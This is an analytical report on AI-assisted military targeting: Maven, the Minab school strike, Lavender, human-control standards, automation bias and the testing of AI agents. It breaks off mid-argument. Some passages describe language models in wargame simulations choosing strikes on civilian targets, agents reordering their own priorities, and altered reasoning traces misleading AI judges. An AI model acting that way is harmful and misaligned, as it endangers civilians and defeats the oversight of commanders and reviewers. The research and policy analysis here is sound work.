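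Maven had more than 50,000 users in May 2026, according to Stanley. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had over 100,000 by September. Stanley says that users from forward-deployed operators to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the President all look through a "single-pane-of-glass".

A shared display makes it easier for senior leaders to bypass intermediate levels of command, although it doesn't change anyone's authority. Suppose a corps commander sees a truck carrying rockets and approves a strike directly. The brigade commander, who would normally have handled the request, knows that a reconnaissance patrol is hiding in a barn 200 metres away and hasn't entered the patrol in the system for fear of interception. The corps commander had the authority to approve the strike, but doing so directly bypassed the only person who could have stopped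 it.

There is no public evidence that this has happened with Maven. A simple safeguard would be to require a senior leader who directly approves a strike to notify the bypassed headquarters and give it a short time to object.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven, reported by CSET, is that the U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it several years ago to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003, the year of the invasion of Iraq.

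A hundredfold reduction is so large that some of it is probably real. But the comparison is between a peacetime demonstration and a war, and armies gained much better networks, sensors and digital maps in between, so Maven can't account for the whole difference. The comparison also measures how much targeting work a team can do, not how often the team is right.

NATO has bought a version too. It reached full operational capability in August 2026, and some 550 people have used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). All 32 member nations have access. In Forces News's *Melting the frozen middle* (2026), Colonel Arnel David, who runs NATO's Maven task force, says that generals and admirals support the software but that many middle-ranking officers would rather "stick with the PowerPoint", an attitude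 he calls dangerous. Some of them may simply dislike change, but officers of that rank also do much of the checking in a headquarters, so it would be worth asking what they think the software gets wrong.

A shared NATO display doesn't give members a common authority to approve attacks. A Dutch and an American officer may see the same bridge nominated as a target while their governments have set different limits on attacking it. The system would need to show whose approval each attack requires.

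### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

American forces used Maven on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran run by U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) dates the start to 28 February. The campaign officially lasted 38 days, until Iran agreed to a ceasefire on the night of 7 April. In that time American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). About 4,000 of these were dynamic, meaning that they appeared after aircraft had taken off.

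The 13,000 targets over 38 days average about 342 a day, of which about 105 were dynamic. The pace was fastest at the start. Air Force Times cites a Washington Post report of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CENTCOM counted about 6,000 in the first 13 days, or about 460 a day, which leaves about 280 a day for the remaining 25 days.

Stanley says that Maven and a related data platform cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and adds in the same statement that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. The two claims must refer to different parts of the process, and the "seconds" can hardly include a careful human review. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, made a similar claim about seconds but said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

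### How long could a reviewer look?

The Pentagon hasn't published how many people reviewed these targets, but the time available per check can be calculated for a staff of any given size. It is the total minutes the reviewers work in a day, divided by the total number of checks on all targets. Twenty people working 12-hour shifts and checking each target once would have 20 × 720 ÷ 342, or 42 minutes, per check.

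| Assumed staffing | Average day (342 targets) | First day (1,000 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| One approver on duty at all times | 4.2 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts, one check per target | 42 minutes | 14 minutes |
| The same 20, three separate checks per target | 14 minutes per check | 4.8 minutes per check |
| 2,000 reviewers on 12-hour shifts, one check per target | 70 hours | 24 hours |

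These are upper limits because they assume that reviewers do nothing else and look only at targets that the force later strikes. If the 20 reviewers also rejected one candidate for every two they passed, their time for each candidate would fall from 42 minutes to 28. A single approver has the least time per target, but armies can give each approver more time by delegating approval to more people, as American forces may well have done.

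However, analysts prepared many targets before the war, so a file reviewed for 90 seconds on 28 February could have taken days to prepare. One military base may also count as a dozen targets, all covered by one review. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) lists seven categories of target that add up to only about 7,500, so outsiders can't tell what the other 5,000-plus targets were or how hard each was to judge.

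The calculation can't show how long anyone looked at a target in Iran, or how carefully. It does suggest that a staff as small as the XVIII Airborne Corps's would have had little time for disagreement on the first day. If three specialists each have under five minutes, none of them can phone another headquarters and wait for an answer.

Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London told MyJoyOnline that putting speed and scale first leaves "very little time for meaningful verification of targets". At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports her argument that people making the final decision often lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.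 Rules on how much human judgement an attack requires cannot restore the time lost to the pace of a campaign.

### Does Agent Network select targets?

The Pentagon wants to shorten the process further with Agent Network, a system of AI agents it launched in June 2026. The combatant commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners in the project. It builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on software from Lumbra to coordinate the agents. The agents are meant to give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

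The announcement also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". "Strike" clearly means that no weapon fires until a person approves, but the meaning of "select" is less clear. Suppose the agents find 60 possible targets and show the commander the five they rank highest. The commander approves three and refuses two. In the official sense, the commander selected every target, but the agents excluded the other 55 without anyone reviewing them.

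A ranking that drops a few good targets wastes an opportunity, which is much less serious than an unlawful strike. The Department could go further and argue that only the approvals matter, because leaving a target off a list kills nobody. But the same ranking also determines which doubtful targets reach the commander. For example, a warehouse with weak evidence against it may look quite convincing on a list with four obvious missile sites.

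The armed forces could test how much the ranking matters by giving a large group of officers the same five options, in an order shuffled for each officer, and asking each to choose one. If the order had no influence, officers would choose the option in each position about a fifth of the time. If they chose the top option three-fifths of the time, the order would be determining many of their choices. The Department doesn't appear to have published such a test. Until it does, it is reasonable to accept that Agent Network doesn't approve attacks, but not that commanders select targets independently of it.

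### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the Iran campaign, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Investigators have examined this error more closely than any other in the campaign. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, reports at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

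ProPublica reports that on 7 March President Trump blamed Iran for the attack on the school, without giving evidence. Four days later, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, which American forces were attacking. Officers at CENTCOM had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources for a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also thought an intelligence error was probably the cause.

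The Minab school was easy to recognise. It had been behind its own wall since 2016, and recent satellite images showed painted walls and sports fields, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems weren't connected. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had also bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

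Bloomberg published a longer investigation in September 2026. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, and Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarise it. Erfan's headline goes well beyond the findings, since the article lists reliance on AI as only one of three failures, alongside old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. CENTCOM's civilian harm prevention team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team had reviewed the site.

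The claims about AI have very different levels of support.

| Claim | Who makes it | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| American forces used Maven to choose targets in the campaign | Pentagon officials, on the record | Established |
| CENTCOM officers built the school's coordinates from old data | People briefed on the investigation | Well supported, though the Pentagon hasn't published its report |
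| Maven reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes | Officials cited by Bloomberg | Plausible, and consistent with the Pentagon's own claims |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag the old data, and it didn't | Officials cited by Bloomberg | Alleged |
| AI picked out the school as a target | Early speculation | No public evidence |

Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software caused the strike. It later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This shows that such a check was feasible within months, though it doesn't prove that the company was at fault.

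Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people for the error. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups it with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Those cases show that such errors can happen without a system like Maven, but they don't rule out that AI contributed to the one in Minab. If staff believed that the software was checking the data, they had less reason to check it themselves, and the pace gave them less opportunity to do so.

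The failure seems to have occurred mostly before approval. An approver who received a file describing a naval base had no obvious reason to refuse, and more time with the same file might not have helped. A recent photograph, a link between two databases, or one of the nine people CENTCOM had lost would have helped. Software that compared every file with the latest satellite image could prevent some errors like this one, which is a good argument for using AI to vet targets even if one distrusts it to nominate them.

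Striking more targets also leads to more mistakes unless the error rate falls. If one target file in 200 is dangerously out of date, a force that strikes 1,000 targets from such files hits five wrong places, and one that strikes 13,000 hits 65. A force that strikes ten times as many targets has to cut its error rate by 90% to avoid making more mistakes. As of early December 2026, the public can't judge whether CENTCOM cut its error rate that much. Investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to CNN's report in Egypt Independent, but an official said the failures went back years and needed further examination.

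### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza had already raised similar questions. In November 2023 and April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published articles describing two systems, based largely on accounts from unnamed intelligence officers. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

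According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The army had checked a sample of the system's selections and found about 90% of them correct. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake, though the army didn't attack everyone on the list.

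The Israeli military has said publicly that it uses the Gospel to produce targets quickly. It disputes the account of Lavender, which it describes as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack. It also says that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that analysts must examine each target independently under its rules and international law.

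Both sides agree that the two systems exist and that people formally approve the attacks, but they disagree about what the approval involved. Both accounts could be largely accurate, because the reply describes the rules and the officers describe what they say happened under pressure. Records of how long each file stayed open and how often officers rejected a name would do much to settle the disagreement, but the military hasn't released any.

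The 20 seconds is the time reviewers reportedly spent, while the 14 minutes calculated for Iran is the most that a hypothetical staff could have spent. The errors also differ. A new photograph can correct an outdated record of a building that was a barracks ten years ago, but a photograph of a man shows very little about whether he belongs to an armed group, which is a judgement about his conduct and contacts. A brief check therefore protects people on Lavender's list much less than it protects buildings.

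Some critics have linked Palantir to these systems. In its reply, Palantir disputes allegations that it supplies the Israeli military with target identification and quotes a critic who acknowledges that the +972 investigation doesn't name the company.

### Testing a model's choice of targets

Records from real wars are mostly secret, so researchers have tested language models in simulations. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each, six copies of one model played six invented countries over 14 turns. On every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the actions were strikes, with five each on military targets (such as an airbase), dual-use targets (such as a power station) and civilian targets (such as a hospital).

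Strikes on purely civilian targets violate the principle of distinction, which requires armed forces to attack only military objectives. Strikes on dual-use targets are lawful in some circumstances.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 |
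| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use strike an expected death toll, averaged from three historical attacks. These estimates ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The region where the crisis took place made little difference.

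The differences between models partly support Drinkall's argument that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal risk. Llama made significantly more strikes on civilian targets than Gemini, but GPT-4o's count wasn't clearly different from either model's. The three models hardly differed on dual-use targets.

The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression. A simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so a player choosing at random would have made about 42 civilian strikes. Llama averaged 3.47 and Gemini 0.90, so all three models avoided such targets, though not reliably. The study had no human comparison group, and all three models are much less capable than those of late 2026. Results for a model playing a whole country may not apply to a model that ranks targets for a military staff that includes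 lawyers.

The bigger limitation for the approval of attacks is that the simulation labelled every target correctly. If a model nominated a target labelled "civilian hospital", a human approver would presumably refuse at once. At Minab, the file described a school as part of a base, so a model with a perfect score in Drinkall's test could have recommended that strike, and a careful lawyer could have cleared it.

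A more realistic test would give models several hundred target files, including a few with old coordinates and a recent image of a playground, and count how many of the flawed files each model flags. Officers should review the same files with and without a model's help, with some officers given an hour per file and others five minutes.

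## Human judgement and supervision

An officer may take 20 seconds or an hour to approve a strike, and in either case a human has made the decision. Armed forces, diplomats and campaigners disagree about how much thought that decision requires. They use four main standards, and a system can meet one while failing another.

### Four standards for human involvement

A weapon with a human "in the loop" may find and track a target, but a person must approve each attack. A weapon with a human "on the loop" fires without approval unless a person stops it in time. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these standards to two Pentagon categories, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons.

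Neither loop standard specifies what the person has to know. "Meaningful human control" is an attempt to specify it. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase to the debate in 2013, objecting both to weapons that no human controls and to people pressing a button whenever a computer prompts them. Governments have never agreed on a definition. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, such as the presence of a hospital. At least one person who designs or uses it must also understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for the result. On this account, meaningful control doesn't require a separate approval for each attack.

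The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgement by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, without choosing every target. In 2016 the US delegation told the United Nations that the wording was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the circumstances. This is a fair point, since a ship under missile attack can't wait as long as a drone over a town. But the standard sets no minimum, which makes it very hard for an outsider to show that a weapon fails it.

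The table applies all four standards to three weapons and to a list of suspects of the kind Israeli officers described in Gaza. The entries in the last two columns are judgements, because neither standard has an agreed threshold.

| System | Does a person approve each attack? | Can a person stop it? | Meaningful human control? | Appropriate human judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altius attack drone, as its maker described its use in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the operator can tell what the target is | Probably |
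| Patriot air defence in automatic mode | No | Yes, briefly | Doubtful, if operators can't check what the system has identified | Probably, against incoming missiles |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars | No | No, once launched | Possibly, if only enemy radars are in the area | Possibly, for the same reason |
| A list of suspects, approved at 20 seconds each | Yes | Yes, until the weapon is released | No | The directive that sets this standard doesn't cover the list |

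The suspect list and the Harpy show how far the standards can diverge. Attacks based on the list always have a human in the loop, but they fail any serious version of meaningful human control. Although the Harpy has nobody in the loop, a commander who sends it over open desert towards one known enemy radar may understand the likely result much better than the officer with the list.

Whether an operator is in the loop or on the loop can depend on procedure as well as engineering. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack, which puts the operator in the loop. An army could therefore weaken human control of the same drone by changing its procedures.

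### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the latest published version of Directive 3000.09. It classifies weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find candidates, rank them and time the shot.
- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it.
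- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator halt an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

A "specific target group" could be one particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. Just Security tests this definition with an example in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted from the air 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, because the formation the operator selected no longer exists. If the swarm may do so, it is choosing which vehicles belonged to that formation, which looks a lot like target selection.

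Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will keep to the time and area its operators intended and, if it cannot, will stop or request more instructions. They also check that it has had a legal review and that trained operators can understand its displays and switch its functions off.

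Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or drones against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only objects, not people, as targets. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would therefore be exempt, while a ground robot that finds and attacks trucks along a road would need both approvals. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

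The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Just Security takes it to mean that the US military doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but notes that the Pentagon hasn't said so directly.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that isn't a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most for command and control. The directive applies when a drone's own software suggests targets to its operator, but generally not when a program at headquarters suggests the same targets to the same officer, although the law of war and the rules of engagement still do. Senior reviewers applying the directive would therefore have had no reason to ask whether Maven could detect the outdated file behind the Minab strike. Just Security similarly finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action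 would fit.

### What Congress may change

President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

Congress has been working on its own rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, attributes the Senate's interest to unease about the administration's changes to its AI policies. In January, Secretary Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove its models' safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

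The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add specific requirements. Systems would have to allow human supervision, let people intervene, end an attack or take manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A weapon with no communications link after launch, such as the Harpy, would apparently have difficulty meeting these requirements, even though it might satisfy the current directive.

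The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and bar AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would give much of the responsibility for checking these systems to the Pentagon's operational test office. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, so most of the new checks might not be carried out.

The House version was less specific but broader in one respect. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it called for guidelines on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. This would cover planning and targeting software, which the directive leaves out.

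On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released text for the act that they described as negotiated. The House released a version the same day, and the headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) indicates that the two chambers had not settled everything. The Senate committee's announcement doesn't mention autonomous weapons. The June provisions are therefore best treated as proposals until Congress passes a final text that contains them.

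### The UN talks and the Trump-Xi talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts certain weapons. The experts' 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", while "context-appropriate" keeps most of the flexibility the United States wanted. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* had set a 2026 target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. In July 2026, Just Security reported that the talks had not met their main goals, partly because governments still disagreed about what such a weapon is.

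The United States and China gave different accounts of what their presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said that he and Xi Jinping saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further than Trump, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

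Even if both governments accepted Bessent's version, "involved" is a weak requirement, because an officer who reads a one-line summary and presses a button would meet it. China's phrase sounds stronger, but it concerns AI in general and doesn't define control. Neither side has described a way to check the other's compliance.

### When supervision is real

Supervision works only if the supervisor has time to think, information from sources besides the supervised system, enough competence to recognise an error, and the power to refuse. Two well-documented disasters show how these conditions can fail.

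On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission. Both crew members died. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and the Tornado didn't respond to electronic requests for identification. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system again misclassified an aircraft as a missile.

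On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. It was climbing, as the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded.

The table draws on the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado and the US Navy's investigation of the Vincennes.

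| Condition | Patriot and the Tornado | USS Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About one minute | Less than four minutes after the captain learned of the possible threat |
| Independent information | Little, because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Available, but the crew misread or overlooked it |
| Competence | Fully trained, but on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms | Trained, but under great stress in the middle of a battle |
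| Power to refuse | Yes, though the crew thought that waiting could kill them | Yes, and the captain held the final decision |

The Tornado case fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

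The Vincennes case is often cited alongside it, but the error was different. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. They expected an attack and seem to have interpreted what they saw to fit. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. More trust in the computer's altitude reading might have saved the airliner, so more human judgement doesn't always make a decision safer.

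Both the captain and the battery crew had formal authority to hold fire, which would have satisfied a rule requiring a human in the loop. But the rule would not have provided the missing radio link or made an officer recheck the altitude.

Even rare errors also become likely when a system is used on a large scale. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the war while up to 60 Patriot units were deployed. This created millions of opportunities for a Patriot unit to misidentify a friendly aircraft. If the chance of a fatal misidentification were one in a million, three million encounters would produce three on average. The board recommended giving operators more control over the system, which had been largely automatic.

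### Experiments on automation bias

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports results from 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as well tested.

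People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how hard the task was, how confident people were in their own ability, and how the researchers had described the AI.

This suggests that a short course on AI could do harm if it takes officers from suspicion to overconfidence and stops there. But the researchers measured people's knowledge of AI and did not assign it at random. People who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, such as education, so the study doesn't show that more training would correct the bias. The participants were members of the public who looked at aircraft on a screen. They had no training in the task, and no lives were at risk.

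Newer studies with officers don't yet fill this gap. In Lushenko's experiment at the American war colleges, officers rated how much they trusted imaginary systems but never had to catch a system's mistake. The Army War College team that defended a flawed plan because "the machine said it was okay" behaved in a way consistent with automation bias, but that was one team in one exercise.

Richard and colleagues review studies from other fields showing that automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but makes people worse at recovering when it fails. As a system becomes more reliable, its operators watch it less closely. How much time operators have to intervene is one of the best predictors of whether they succeed, and often matters more than their experience. Explaining a system's answers helps less than one might hope, because a plausible explanation can make people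 rely more on a wrong answer.

### Why agents are hard to test

A supervisor who can't check every output has to rely partly on earlier testing, which is less dependable for AI agents. Richard and colleagues studied 240 testing practices, documented mainly in American, British and NATO sources, and found that the practices rest on eight assumptions. In their analysis, AI agents weaken all eight.

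| What testers assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Two actions that look alike can have very different consequences |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses some of its sources while it runs |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | Users may add new tools, subagents or an ally's system after testing |
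| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between trials |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories change behaviour even if the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent may reorder its own priorities |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents send each other material that no tester supplied |
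| A human can supervise the system | The agent may be too fast, opaque or changeable to follow |

In one example, an agent proposes two transfers of units. One moves a maintenance unit between rear areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who puts both in a class called "unit transfers" and samples one of them might test only the harmless move.

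Changing priorities also make an agent's decisions hard to test. An agent might move fuel from one division to another because new intelligence shows a threat there, or because it has misunderstood what the commander wants. The order looks the same in both cases, so the tester would have to know the agent's reasons. Testers currently have no standard way to tell sensible adaptation from drift.

Small error rates matter in long chains of steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without error only 67% of the time. Errors often aren't independent, so the actual rate can differ from this estimate.

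Richard and colleagues conclude that the weak point is the inference from test results to behaviour in service. Even if the results are accurate and the paperwork is complete, the system in use a month later may differ from the one that passed. The researchers ran no trials, and classified test programmes may already address some of the problems. Still, the possibility that a system has changed since testing is a good reason to doubt any promise of "rigorous testing" that doesn't explain how long the results remain valid.

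### Narrower assurances

According to Richard and colleagues, broad claims that an agent is safe for military command don't have enough support, but narrower claims could be supported as methods mature.

Testers would certify an agent for a bounded mission, meaning a stated role and set of conditions, such as proposing supply routes for one corps with a working network. Makers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle. Wartime conditions are harder to specify because an enemy will look for ones the certification doesn't cover.

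Testers could also judge the steps an agent took to reach an answer, instead of only the answer. A plan can look sound even though the agent used the wrong tool or did something unsafe. Another AI model can help review records of these steps, but it needs testing too. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the AI judge's false-positive rate by as much as 90%.

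Software can enforce some rules while the agent runs. For example, it might block any order to move a unit unless a named officer has authorised that kind of move. Such checks work much better for precise rules than for a commander's broad intent. Some offer only a stated probability of compliance, so the expected number of violations depends on how many decisions the agent makes. An agent that follows a rule 99.9% of the time and makes 1,000 relevant decisions a day will break it about once a day.

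Finally, testers can run the same scenario many times and report how much the results vary. Without that figure, they may mistake a chance difference for an improvement. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs.

Some of this evidence can only come from monitoring agents in service. Richard and colleagues therefore say commanders must keep renewing the decision to field an agent, with expiry dates for test results and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty.

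They identify human supervision as the eighth assumption but don't assess how to assure it. Supervision depends on the operator and the system together, so testing it requires experiments with people, which their collection of practices didn't include. The stability problem also affects supervision, because an operator can't learn how far to trust an agent whose performance has no known baseline.

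A high approval rate should not be treated as evidence of good supervision. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. One officer rejects exactly those 20, while another rejects 20 at random and catches an average of 0.4 errors. Both approve 98% of the recommendations. A headquarters could tell the two officers apart by recording the reasons for each rejection and by occasionally planting a known error during an exercise to see who finds it.

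## Responsibility for decisions made with AI

An officer who approves an AI agent's recommendations without reading them is supervising poorly, but not necessarily committing a crime. If civilians die as a result, calling the officer "responsible" could mean at least four things.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose an artillery battery shells a village.

| Kind | Example | What it depends on |
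|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for a task | A sergeant had the job of checking the coordinates | Whose job it was |
| Accountability to a superior | The battery's captain has to explain the error to the battalion commander | The captain's position, even if someone else made the mistake |
| Criminal liability for one's own order | The captain ordered the fire, knowing that only civilians lived there | What the captain did, knew and intended |
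| Command responsibility | The battalion commander knew that the battery was shelling villages and let it continue | A subordinate's crime and the commander's failure to prevent or punish it |

A captain can have a sergeant check coordinates but remains accountable for the result. If the sergeant accidentally swaps two digits, the error could end the captain's career even though neither committed a war crime.

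Official statements on AI often don't specify which kind of responsibility they mean. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". A force could satisfy this principle by naming an accountable commander for every AI system, without assigning anyone to check what the system leaves out.

### Command responsibility and machines

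Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets out when a military commander is criminally liable for the acts of others:

1. Forces under the commander committed a crime that the court can try, such as a war crime.
2. The commander had effective control over those forces.
3. The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it.
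4. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.
5. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

The "should have known" standard is demanding because it can make commanders liable for crimes they knew nothing about. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Commanders have some protection because they are only required to take reasonable measures. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what he could do from another country.

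The United States, China, Russia and Israel have not joined the Rome Statute, but command responsibility also exists in customary law and in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

A machine can't be a subordinate in this sense because it can't commit a crime. The court tries only human beings, and war crimes generally require intent and knowledge. If a software fault causes a drone to attack a hospital, no subordinate has committed a crime for which the commander could be liable. The commander also can't refer the drone to a prosecutor. Judges would find it hard to extend the rule to machines because the Statute requires them to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy.

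Command responsibility still applies to people who use AI systems. If drone operators deliberately attack a market and their commander lets them continue, the operators are the commander's subordinates and the drone is their weapon. A commander who keeps ordering launches of a drone after learning that it hits hospitals may be directly liable for those orders.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that AI could cause deaths for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Their combined argument runs roughly as follows:

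1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control and foresee it well enough.
3. Some machines that learn or choose for themselves behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users can control or foresee well enough.
4. So neither makers nor users are responsible for some of the deaths these machines cause.
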